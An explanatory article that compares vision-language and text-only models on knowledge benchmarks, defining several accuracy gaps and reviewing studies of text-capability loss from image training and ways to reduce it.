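# Why multimodal language models can trail text-only models on domain knowledge questions

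## What is being compared when a multimodal model is said to trail a text-only one?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually make one by taking a finished text-only model, called the text backbone, and training it further on images. Researchers have found that some VLMs answer specialist questions, for instance in medicine or science, less accurately than a text-only model. They often call this shortfall a "modality gap", but reports of such gaps use several different measurements, and a model can do badly on one and well on the rest.

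Ticks transmit the infection that causes erythema migrans, the spreading rash of early Lyme disease. An examiner could test a model on this fact in three ways. The first is to type the question "Which animal transmits the infection that causes erythema migrans?" The second is to submit a screenshot of that question. The third is to submit a photograph of the rash and ask which animal transmits the infection that causes it, without naming the condition. A dermatologist would answer "ticks" each time and hardly notice the difference, but for a VLM the difference is large. With the screenshot, it must also read the words from an image, and with the photograph, it must recognise the rash before it can use any fact about it. A text-only model can take only the typed version.

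### How a picture reaches the language model

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early VLM whose design fits in two short equations. LLaVA is old by the field's standards, but the open models tested in *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) still share its basic design.

The image first passes through a vision encoder, a network that turns it into numerical features. The encoder cuts the image into small squares and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. An image 224 pixels on a side, cut into squares of 14 pixels, gives 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. Liu and colleagues took their encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that had learned to match pictures with captions. With X for the image, g for the encoder and Z for the features, this step is

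Z = g(X)

A projector then converts the features into the form in which the language model receives words. In LLaVA the projector is a single matrix W, and the conversion is a multiplication:

H = W · Z

The vectors in H are the visual tokens. They have the same length as word vectors, so the backbone can process both in one sequence. The multiplication guarantees only that the lengths match. Training determines whether the visual tokens from a photograph of a rash affect the backbone's output in the same way as the words "erythema migrans".

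The backbone takes in the visual tokens along with the typed question and produces its answer one token at a time, where each token x depends on the image, the question and the answer so far:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × …

Most of the model's knowledge about ticks is presumably in the backbone, since that is the part trained on a vast amount of text.

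Newer models mostly add to these parts rather than replace them. In Qwen3-VL (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), the projector is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token, so 256 features would become 64 tokens. The model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the backbone, which gives those layers more visual detail.

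A typed question with no image skips a VLM's encoder and projector, so the VLM's score on such questions measures its backbone after the later training.

### The order of training

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the projector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. This stage cannot change the model's answers to text-only questions, because the weights that produce them stay fixed. The second stage was visual instruction tuning, which means training a VLM on images paired with questions or instructions and their answers. Liu and colleagues used 158,000 such examples, which GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote from text alone, using captions and the coordinates of objects in each picture. The encoder stayed frozen, but the backbone's weights changed along with the projector's, so the model can lose text knowledge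 from this stage on.

The Qwen Team also starts by training the projector alone, on about 67 billion tokens. It then trains all the parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens of mixed text and image data, while the longest permitted input grows from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens. After that come fine-tuning on long worked solutions, distillation from stronger models (training on what those models produce) and reinforcement learning. Qwen3-VL therefore differs from its original backbone for many reasons, only some of which involve images. This makes it useful to compare a matched pair, meaning a VLM and a text-only model that share a backbone, a size and a generation of training. A comparison across families or sizes mixes the effect of image training with everything else that differs.

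In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this sequence of training a language model first and adding images afterwards the dominant approach. The alternative is native multimodal training, in which developers mix images with text from early in pretraining. The meaning of "native" varies a little. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) reserve it for models trained on all kinds of input at once, without starting from a pretrained language model or vision encoder. *InternVL3* (2025) uses it for a single pretraining stage that interleaves image-text data with large text corpora and updates every parameter.

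In both usages, "native" describes how a model is trained, not its architecture. Shukor and colleagues train some native models with a separate vision encoder ("late fusion") and others as a single network that takes in nearly raw image patches ("early fusion"). *More Than Seeing* (2026) uses early fusion and counts prediction errors only on text tokens, so the images serve as context for predicting text.

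A native multimodal model is trained from scratch, so it has no text-only backbone to compare it with. Wu and colleagues instead train text-only models as controls, which means choosing whether to match them on text tokens or on compute. They approximate training compute as C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. Their largest mixture has 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal ones, so the multimodal model uses 30% more compute than a text-only control of the same size trained on the same text. If both are instead limited to the control's compute, the multimodal model sees only about 192 billion text tokens in the same mixture. A deficit found when text tokens are matched may therefore not appear when compute is matched, and vice versa.

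### What counts as a domain knowledge question

A domain knowledge question is one that people can normally answer only after studying the subject. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) makes this distinction when it contrasts specialised subjects with the commonsense tests of the time, which required abilities that nearly every child has. One of its medical questions describes a man with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, during which the surgeon tied off several vessels in the neck, and asks which damaged vessel explains the finding. The candidate has to work out that the parathyroid glands are involved and know which vessels supply them. Even a "knowledge" question tends to need some reasoning, which makes it harder to tell whether a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning.

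Their test, MMLU, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) draws partly on MMLU for its 12,032 harder questions in 14 fields, most with ten options. Its expert reviewers removed questions that needed an image or a table. GPQA's main set has 448 graduate-level science questions that, according to Sun and colleagues, experts answer correctly and non-experts often get wrong. *SuperGPQA* (2025), from the research group M-A-P, extends graduate-level testing to 26,529 questions in 285 disciplines, including ones that other tests neglect, such as agriculture and light industry.

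All of those are text benchmarks. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) has about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects that come with charts, medical images, chemical structures, sheet music and other pictures. Yue, Ni and colleagues left out law and linguistics because they could not find enough suitable questions with images. MMMU and MMLU therefore test different material, so subtracting one score from the other tells us very little.

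### Five differences of accuracy

Each measure below is one accuracy minus another, in percentage points, assuming both were obtained with the same prompt, reasoning limit and scoring. The numbers in the examples are invented.

Text loss compares two models on the same typed questions:

text loss = text-only model's accuracy − VLM's accuracy

If a backbone correctly answers 160 of 200 pharmacology questions (80%) and the VLM built from it correctly answers 150 (75%), the text loss is 5 percentage points. The test contains no images, so weak perception cannot be the cause. The obvious explanation is that further training damaged the stored knowledge or the model's ability to retrieve it, but a change in how the model works through its answers could cause the same loss.

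At least one published measure cannot show such a loss. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced "multi-modal leakage" to detect VLMs that had memorised test items. The measure subtracts the backbone's score from the VLM's on image questions with the images removed, and sets any negative result to zero. *The Expense of Seeing* (2026) objects that this hides cases where training made the VLM worse than its backbone. If the VLM scores 40% and the backbone 45%, the formula returns 0.

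The format gap concerns one VLM and one set of questions, typed and then turned into pictures:

format gap = accuracy on typed questions − accuracy on the same content as images

A model that answers 82 of 100 typed questions and 74 of the same questions as screenshots has a format gap of 8 points. Sun and colleagues call this the modality gap, and they render the text in black on a white canvas of 1280 × 720 pixels. The same weights handle both versions, so missing knowledge would lower both scores and leave little difference between them. A format gap more likely comes from misread characters, or from the model reasoning less when the question is an image.

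*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes a related comparison using 1,730 questions adapted from MMMU, each presented in an ordinary version and again as a screenshot or photograph. The ordinary version already contains a picture, so the difference in scores shows the effect of moving the wording into the image too. It does not measure how reading a diagram compares with reading prose.

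The recall gap goes back to the photograph of the rash:

recall gap = accuracy when the question names the thing − accuracy when the image only shows it

Suppose a VLM correctly answers 74 of 100 questions when the conditions are named, and 60 of the same 100 when photographs replace the names. The interpretation of this 14-point recall gap depends on whether the model recognised the conditions. If nobody checked, weak perception is as plausible as any other explanation. If the tester counted only conditions that the model could name from the photograph, the likelier explanation is that information from the image reaches the backbone in a form, or at a stage, that does not call up the stored facts.

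Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, make that check. Their example is a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier with the question of which country it is in, and they discard any image whose subject the VLM misidentifies. For VLMs with a separate backbone, however, they put the named question to the backbone and the pictured one to the VLM, and the resulting difference has two parts:

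backbone, named − VLM, shown = (backbone, named − VLM, named) + (VLM, named − VLM, shown)

The first bracket is text loss and the second is the recall gap. If the backbone scores 80% in the example above, the total is 20 points, of which 6 are text loss and 14 are the recall gap. Splitting the total this way requires testing the VLM itself on the named questions.

The question-set gap comes from examinations in which only some questions have pictures:

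question-set gap = accuracy on text-only questions − accuracy on the exam's image questions

A model that answers 270 of 300 text-only questions (90%) and 70 of 100 image questions (70%) has a question-set gap of 20 points. This gap is the easiest of the five to compute and the hardest to interpret, because the two groups contain different questions and the image questions may be harder for anyone. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Japanese licensing examinations for 11 health professions, reports the two scores separately for this reason. The share of questions with images also varies widely by profession, with 4.3% for nursing and 43.8% for dentistry in its evaluation set. A question-set gap is compatible with nearly every proposed explanation, including that nothing is wrong with the model.

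For image benefit, the tester asks the image questions twice and takes the picture away the second time:

image benefit = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

The benefit of images is a model's score with them minus its score without them, so a model that scores 65% with images and 45% without has a benefit of 20 points. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* calls this "multi-modal gain", and *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) calls it "image contribution". A larger benefit is normally better. A benefit near zero suggests that the model answers from its text prior, meaning what it expects the answer to be from the wording and its stored knowledge before it uses the image. The opposite is visual grounding, which means basing the answer on what the image shows. But the benefit can also be low because an image doesn't help answer the question,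 as with "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which has appeared in an image benchmark.

Images can help on some questions and hurt on others, and the net figure combines the two effects. Xun and colleagues sort each question by whether the model gets it right in both conditions, only with the image, only without it, or in neither. In the example, the images might have corrected 20 answers out of 100 and made none wrong, or corrected 30 and made 10 wrong. Both give a net gain of 20 points, but the images mislead the model only in the second case.

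### One gap without the others

Suppose we build three VLMs from one backbone and ask each the same 100 questions about skin conditions in all three forms. Each VLM can name every condition from its photograph. The backbone answers 80 of the typed questions correctly.

| | Typed | Screenshot | Photograph | Text loss | Format gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
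| Model B | 80 | 65 | 80 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Model C | 80 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Testing only with photographs would show A trailing the text-only model by 10 points and C by 20, but it would not show that the gaps have different causes. A has trouble with the facts in every format, while C answers as many typed questions as the backbone and falls short only when it has to start from a photograph of the rash. The same test would reveal no problem with B, although B drops 15 points when the question is a screenshot.

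The two remaining measures can vary independently of all this. Any of the three models could show a question-set gap of 20 points on an exam whose picture questions happen to be hard, or an image benefit of zero on a benchmark full of questions like the one about Nebraska.

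## How much text knowledge does a model lose when it learns to read images?

Developers report that their recent vision-language models (VLMs) mostly score within about three points of a text-only model of the same generation on knowledge questions posed in text. Independent tests of VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters have found larger losses, especially when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. All of these figures depend heavily on which text-only model is used for comparison.

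### The LLaVA generation

Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, compared three LLaVA models with their backbones. LLaVA-1.5 and one version of LLaVA-1.6 use Vicuna, while the other version of LLaVA-1.6 uses Mistral. The two LLaVA-1.6 versions differ only in backbone, so comparing them shows its effect. The researchers took the language model out of each VLM and tested it on eight text benchmarks in the same way as the original backbone. The table gives the text loss in percentage points, and a negative number means the VLM did better.

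| Test | Mistral to LLaVA-1.6 | Vicuna to LLaVA-1.6 | Vicuna to LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 6.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 4.2 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 3.1 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 1.5 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
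| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1.2 | −3.3 | −0.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −5.3 | −9.8 | −8.5 |

Mistral got worse on every test except CommonsenseQA. Vicuna improved on six of the eight tests, barely changed on HellaSwag and got worse only in maths. On MMLU, the only test that mostly requires specialist study, Mistral lost about a point and Vicuna improved. The large losses were in arithmetic and in predicting how a passage continues.

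Mistral started out ahead of Vicuna, which led Ratzlaff and colleagues to suggest that stronger backbones lose more. That may be right, but they compared only two backbones, which differ in much more than strength.

The gains on CommonsenseQA are odd because the models saw no pictures during the test. For each VLM, the researchers examined 20 questions that it answered correctly and its backbone got wrong. In 60% of the cases, the relevant knowledge was something a picture could convey, such as where cars usually travel very fast. The researchers infer that the models learned some common sense from images. But they did not classify the rest of the test this way, so 60% could be the usual share of such questions in CommonsenseQA. LLaVA's later training data also included academic question sets, so practice at answering questions might have helped too.

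### What merging recovered

Ratzlaff and colleagues then tried to undo the damage to the Mistral version without any further training. Their method, model merging, moves the VLM's weights part of the way back towards those of its backbone:

merged weights = VLM weights + α × (backbone weights − VLM weights)

They apply this only where the two models differ most and leave the smaller differences alone. With α at 0 the result is the unchanged VLM, and as α nears 1 it approaches Mistral. (The formula printed in the paper has the subtraction the other way round, which would push the model away from Mistral. The results fit only the direction given here, because at α = 0.95 the merged model scores almost exactly what Mistral does.)

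Moving the VLM's weights a tenth of the way back toward Mistral's (α = 0.1) recovered most of the loss. The GSM8K score rose from 32.8% to 43.1%, above Mistral's 39.5%. MMLU rose from 57.8% to 59.3%, just above Mistral's 59.0%, and HellaSwag regained 4.5 of its 6.3 lost points. RACE-H fell by half a point. Since such a small change reversed the whole MMLU loss, the facts were probably still in the VLM's weights but had become harder to retrieve.

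The same step raised scores on three of five image tests and lowered them on the other two. The gain on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, looks suspiciously large, from 40.6 to 62.9. The Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6 scored 63.0 without merging, so the Mistral version may have had trouble giving its answers in the expected form, which merging happened to fix. Larger steps severely damaged the model's ability to use images. At α = 0.5, its accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, fell from 55% to 14%.

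Merging has not reversed every kind of loss. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) tried seven merging settings on newer VLMs to restore performance on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. None of the settings recovered what Qwen2.5-VL had lost, and most made its performance substantially worse.

Even the direction of the early result is somewhat uncertain. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) also compares Vicuna with a LLaVA model built on it, using MMLU and the ARC science questions, and finds that LLaVA consistently does worse. This study tested the complete VLM with no image attached, whereas Ratzlaff and colleagues extracted the language model first. The paper attributes LLaVA's lower scores to the way a VLM operates when the image is missing. But a text-only question bypasses the encoder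 and projector, so both methods should be running nearly the same weights. A difference in prompt template or scoring seems a more likely explanation for the disagreement, and an MMLU difference of about a point in this generation of models is weak evidence.

### Qwen3-VL and its text-only counterpart

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* compares much stronger models. The largest Qwen3-VL model, 235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Its Thinking version reasons at length before answering, while its Instruct version does not. The report compares each version with a text-only Qwen3 model of the same size from the updated "2507" release.

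| Test | Instruct: text-only | Instruct: VLM | Text loss | Thinking: text-only | Thinking: VLM | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 81.8 | 1.2 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 93.1 | 92.2 | 0.9 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 0.1 |
| GPQA | 77.5 | 74.3 | 3.2 | 81.1 | 77.1 | 4.0 |
| SuperGPQA | 62.6 | 60.4 | 2.2 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 0.6 |
| AIME-25 | 70.3 | 74.7 | −4.4 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 2.6 |
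| HMMT-25 | 55.4 | 57.4 | −2.0 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 6.5 |

The first four rows are knowledge tests (MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU), and the VLM trails on all of them in both versions. Most of the losses are small, and the largest are on GPQA.

The last two rows show results on mathematics competitions. The Instruct VLM beats its text-only counterpart on both, but the Thinking VLM loses on both. The Instruct VLM's lead therefore more likely comes from some other difference in how the Qwen Team trained the two Instruct models than from image training. AIME-25 also has only 30 problems, so 4.4 points is little more than one problem.

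In the Qwen Team's tables, the Instruct version of its flagship VLM outscores the text-only 2507 model on 5 of 17 language tests, and the Thinking version does so on 3 of 22. These results don't support the team's claim that the VLM surpasses its text-only counterpart on the majority of language benchmarks, if the counterpart is the 2507 model. The claim might hold against the earlier text-only Qwen3 of the same size, which the tables leave out.

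### Which text-only model to subtract from

For one of the smaller models, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists both an older text-only model and its 2507 update. These are the scores of the Instruct versions:

| Test | Older text-only | VLM | Newer text-only (2507) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 84.1 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| GPQA | 54.8 | 70.4 | 70.4 |
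| SuperGPQA | 42.2 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
| AIME-25 | 21.6 | 69.3 | 61.3 |

Someone who compared the VLM with the older model would report that learning to read images had added 8.7 points on MMLU-Pro and 15.6 on GPQA. Against the newer model, the VLM is 0.6 points behind on MMLU-Pro and level on GPQA. The VLM's scores are the same in both comparisons. On MMLU-Pro the apparent gain splits like this:

VLM − older = (newer − older) + (VLM − newer) = 9.3 − 0.6 = 8.7

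The text-only model improved by 9.3 points between releases without learning to read images, so better training after the first release is enough to explain all of the VLM's advantage over the older model.

The newer model is therefore the better baseline, but an ideal one would have received exactly the VLM's training minus the images, and neither text-only model did. Choi and colleagues similarly treat the text-only model in each of their pairs as a point of comparison, without assuming that the VLM came directly from it.

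The tables include a 2507 baseline at three sizes (235B, 30B and 4B), each in an Instruct and a Thinking version. Across four knowledge tests, the VLM trails in 22 of 24 comparisons, ties in one and leads in one. More than half of the differences are below one point, and the largest is 6.1 points, for the 4B Instruct model on GPQA. The comparisons reuse the same questions, so they aren't independent, but the VLM trails consistently enough that a small real loss looks likely.

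The only baselines for the 32B and 8B VLMs are older models. The Instruct versions of the VLMs beat these baselines on MMLU-Pro by 6.7 and 8.2 points, much as the 30B model beat its older baseline, so we can learn little from these leads about the effect of learning to read images.

### Outside tests of smaller models

Choi and colleagues ran six VLMs and their four text-only reference models (two of which each serve as the reference for two VLMs) through the same testing software. This comparison is useful because developers choose which baselines go into their own reports. As in the LLaVA study, Choi and colleagues extracted the language model from each VLM. The table again gives text loss in points.

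| VLM | Text-only reference | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | −1.6 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | −3.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | −3.0 | 0.2 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | Olmo-3-7B | 0.0 | not tested | 10.6 | 18.7 |

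On MMLU, the VLMs are on average half a point ahead. MMLU is scored by checking which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. On GPQA Diamond, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and four of the six VLMs lose at least seven points. IFEval needs no specialist knowledge, but the losses there are similar or larger. Choi and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge mostly survives and that the damage is to tasks where the model must follow exact rules about its output. A VLM could therefore do noticeably worse on expert questions while retaining nearly all the facts.

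The MMLU-Pro column fits this account less well. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 are compared with the same text-only model, but one loses 7.4 points and the other 0.2, so how each team trained its VLM must matter a good deal.

The choice of baseline also changes the measured loss for Molmo2-O. Its GPQA score is 10.6 points below Olmo-3's when Choi and colleagues run Olmo-3 themselves, and 19.7 points below the score that Olmo-3's developers published.

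The Qwen Team and Choi and colleagues both compare Qwen3-VL-8B with Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, but they get opposite results. The Qwen Team's Instruct VLM is 8.2 points ahead, while Choi and colleagues find it 3.4 points behind. A likely reason is that Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning, and Choi and colleagues tested it with reasoning on. The Qwen Team reports that Qwen3-8B scores 63.4% without reasoning and 74.6% with it. The Instruct VLM's 71.6% is 8.2 points above the first score but 3.0 points below the second, which is close to the loss Choi and colleagues measured.

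### A case from online shopping

A company with a specialist task has to decide whether to build on a text-only or a multimodal model. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, faced this choice at Alibaba when building a model that judges whether a product on the shopping site Taobao fits a customer's search. The task requires some trade knowledge. For instance, a customer who types "morning C, evening A" is looking for skincare with vitamin C and retinol.

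The team trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text-only Qwen2.5-7B for this task, using the same two stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On ordinary cases, the text-only model correctly separated relevant from irrelevant products 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the vision-language model. On rare and difficult queries, the text-only model scored 71.5% and the vision-language model 69.2%. Where the product's appearance mattered most, the vision-language model scored slightly higher, at 70.3% to 69.8%. Its lead on those cases was much larger on macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight (0.526 to 0.426).

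Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that text-only models have stronger knowledge and reasoning. The two models are the same size and generation, but differences in their training could produce a two-point gap by themselves. Both learned from worked examples written by larger models. The text-only model's examples came mainly from Qwen3-235B, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B describing the product photos. The VLM's examples came entirely from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a smaller model from an earlier generation. The VLM also saw the photo itself, while the text-only model read a description of it. The result therefore doesn't measure text loss, which requires giving both models identical typed questions. It does show that a good written description can make up for not seeing the picture on most of this task.

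### Models from 2026

Matched pairs are harder to find among newer models. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists the Qwen Team's February 2026 release of Qwen3.5 under the title "Towards native multimodal agents". As a native multimodal model, Qwen3.5 would have no text-only backbone to compare it with.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which handles sound as well as images, with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, which it calls a text-only counterpart. The Omni model trails by 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.0 on SuperGPQA and 2.0 on GPQA. But the counterpart belongs to the same natively multimodal family, so "text-only" seems to describe how the team tested it. The comparison therefore gives a rough estimate of the loss from the additional Omni training, but not of any earlier loss from learning to read images. Omni-Flash, in the same table, is 12.5 points behind on SuperGPQA,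 but that gap shouldn't count as text loss because Flash and Plus are different tiers of model.

*WeMM-Video* (2026) compares two of its video-understanding models with the backbones they were trained from, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The smaller model lost 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.5 on SuperGPQA and 3.9 on GPQA. The larger one lost 0.5, 1.3 and 2.2 on the same tests, and gained 0.4 on MMLU-Redux. These losses are about the same size as those in Qwen3-VL, and the largest is again on GPQA. However, at least Qwen3.5-9B could already read images, so the losses come from further multimodal training.

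For native models, the remaining option is to train a text-only control from scratch. Wu and colleagues did this at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They held the amount of text fixed, and average accuracy over 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same however much multimodal data they added. On text questions about spatial relations, the models with the most multimodal data did consistently better than the text-only ones. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because the researchers controlled the training on both sides, though the multimodal models got extra compute as well as extra data. An average over 16 benchmarks could still hide a loss in one specialist field, and models this small answer few expert questions correctly.

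## Why does image training erode text knowledge, and what prevents it?

Teaching a language model to read images changes weights that it also uses for text. If the training data contains little text, those changes can make its answers to text-only questions worse. Developers can limit the damage in several ways, all of which have drawbacks. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge is actually a change in how the model follows instructions.

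### How forgetting happens

Suppose a VLM in training sees a photograph of a leg with the question "Is there a rash?" and the expected answer "yes". The loss is −log p(yes | image, question), which is large when the model finds the expected answer improbable. The training program works out the gradient, meaning how the loss responds to each weight, and moves all the trainable weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

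new weights = old weights − η × gradient of image loss

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Nothing in this formula refers to typed questions, but the backbone uses the same weights when somebody types a question about which animal transmits Lyme disease. For one small step, the effect on typed questions is roughly

change in text loss ≈ −η × (gradient of text loss · gradient of image loss)

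The dot stands for a dot product. The step improves text answers too if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes the product positive, and worsens them if the gradients point in opposing directions. One step has little effect, but many thousands of steps on captions and short answers can change the weights a lot, and without text in the data, no later step corrects the drift. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting, and McCloskey and Cohen described it in small neural networks in 1989.

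### Lost facts and ignored instructions

A model can fail a text exam without having lost any facts. If the exam asks for a single letter and the model replies "Ticks transmit the infection", an automatic marker may count the answer as wrong even if it is correct.

Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, found that visual instruction tuning encourages this kind of failure. They built VLMs on the LLaVA-1.5 design, with Llama 2-Chat 7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the backbone, and tuned them on LLaVA's instruction data, which never specifies the form of an answer. They gave the models simple text tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and told them exactly which word to output. The word could be the natural one, an arbitrary one such as "foo", or the opposite of the truth. When one prompt allowed only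 "positive" or "negative", the original Llama 2 answered "positive", but the VLM answered "The sentiment of the movie review is positive".

The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the paper's worked example, the reply "the movie review is positive" counts as four words because the scoring drops "the". Only "positive" matches the expected answer, so precision is 0.25 and recall is 1. The extra words reduce the F1 score of a correct answer from 1 to 0.4.

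F1 fell after nearly every kind of fine-tuning. To test whether images were responsible, Shiono and colleagues made 5,000 examples with pictures, once with instructions about the answer's format and once without. They also made text-only versions that replaced the pictures with captions. Models trained with format instructions followed instructions better, whether or not their training included images. Missing format instructions therefore seem to explain a good part of the decline.

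Adding the 5,000 picture examples with format instructions to LLaVA's data, at about 3% of the total, raised F1 with both backbones. With Llama 3.1, recall barely changed (66.9% to 67.4%), so the extra examples mainly changed how the model worded its answers. With Llama 2, recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so that model had also been leaving out the required word, perhaps because it ignored the arbitrary and reversed labels. The added examples did little harm on a general test of image understanding, where the Llama 2 version lost one point and the Llama 3.1 version gained 3.6.

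A similar failure can look even more like lost knowledge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to pick the name of a photographed object from four options. Its accuracy on other questions about the same kind of photograph, such as where a species lives, fell from about 53% to 43%. When they replaced one of the wrong options in these questions with the object's name, the original model scored 42%, but the fine-tuned model scored less than 6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model had learned to name the object whatever the question was, whereas a model that had merely forgotten habitats would have no particular reason to choose the name.

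These results fit the earlier finding that merging a VLM's weights slightly back towards its backbone's restored its MMLU score. They don't rule out a real loss of facts in larger models, which go through far more image training than either experiment involved.

### Freezing weights and taking smaller steps

Freezing the backbone, as in the first stage of LLaVA's training, fully preserves the model's performance on typed questions but limits how well it handles images. Li and colleagues trained different parts of the same model on the naming task, then tested it on other kinds of image questions, including MMMU. LoRA, in the third row, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

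| Part trained | Learning rate | Accuracy on the naming task | Change on other image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, all weights | 0.00001 | 91.6% | −33.6 |
| Backbone, all weights | 0.000001 | 91.4% | −1.5 |
| Backbone, LoRA | 0.0001 | 91.1% | −3.0 |
| Vision encoder | 0.000001 | 91.0% | +0.5 |
| Projector | 0.00001 | 89.7% | −0.3 |
| Projector | 0.000001 | 86.9% | +0.1 |

Training only the vision encoder worked almost as well as training the backbone, and training only the projector gave scores a few points lower. But the model could already name 80% of the objects before training. A frozen backbone can't learn new facts about the objects in images, so freezing it should lower scores more in a field where it has little knowledge.

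An encoder trained together with its adapter while the language model stays frozen may also start compensating for the language model's limitations and perceive less well, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). The team therefore dropped this practice for Qwen3-Omni, which handles text, images, audio and video. It now trains the adapters first, then the encoders, and then unfreezes the whole model.

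The main evidence that VLMs resist forgetting is in the table's first two rows, where a learning rate ten times smaller removed nearly all of the damage and lowered the score on the new task by only 0.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that fears of catastrophic forgetting are often overstated, and they found much the same with larger and older models and with microscope and surgical images. They also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on five fields in turn: remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance. With plain fine-tuning at the low learning rate, the model finished with 61.2% on medicine, up from 28.3% before any training. An ordinary LoRA baseline from earlier work finished with 25.8%, below where it started.

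This is good evidence that a hospital or company can adapt a finished VLM to its field without badly damaging the model's other abilities. It is weaker evidence about text loss, because every test included an image and the starting point was already a VLM. Turning a text-only model into a VLM takes much more training (about two trillion tokens for Qwen3-VL), and the model might not learn enough about images if the steps are small enough to leave the backbone nearly unchanged.

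The low learning rate also did not prevent the habit of naming the object. Replacing half of the naming examples with LLaVA's varied instruction data markedly improved performance on the other questions and lowered the naming score by about one point. Adding a set of flower-naming questions hardly helped, so the variety of tasks mattered more than the variety of pictures.

### Mixing in text

Developers can also include text-only data in training, so that some steps directly reduce the model's prediction error on text. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a VLM small enough to run on a phone. Text made up 40% of the data in its main multimodal pretraining stage, compared with about 5% for the previous model. The lab credits this change with reducing the decline in text ability. To limit the decline further, it also kept the peak learning rate below the usual maximum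 for fine-tuning a language model.

We can't tell from comparing the two BlueLM models how much the text share contributed, since the total data also grew from one trillion tokens to four trillion. We do know how much training the text required: vivo AI Lab used 1.6 trillion tokens of text from the same collection it had used to pretrain the backbone. Developers have not agreed on what share of the data should be text. In the corresponding stage of Qwen3-Omni's training, about a quarter of the tokens were text. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, that model's developers increased the share of text when they moved to longer inputs.

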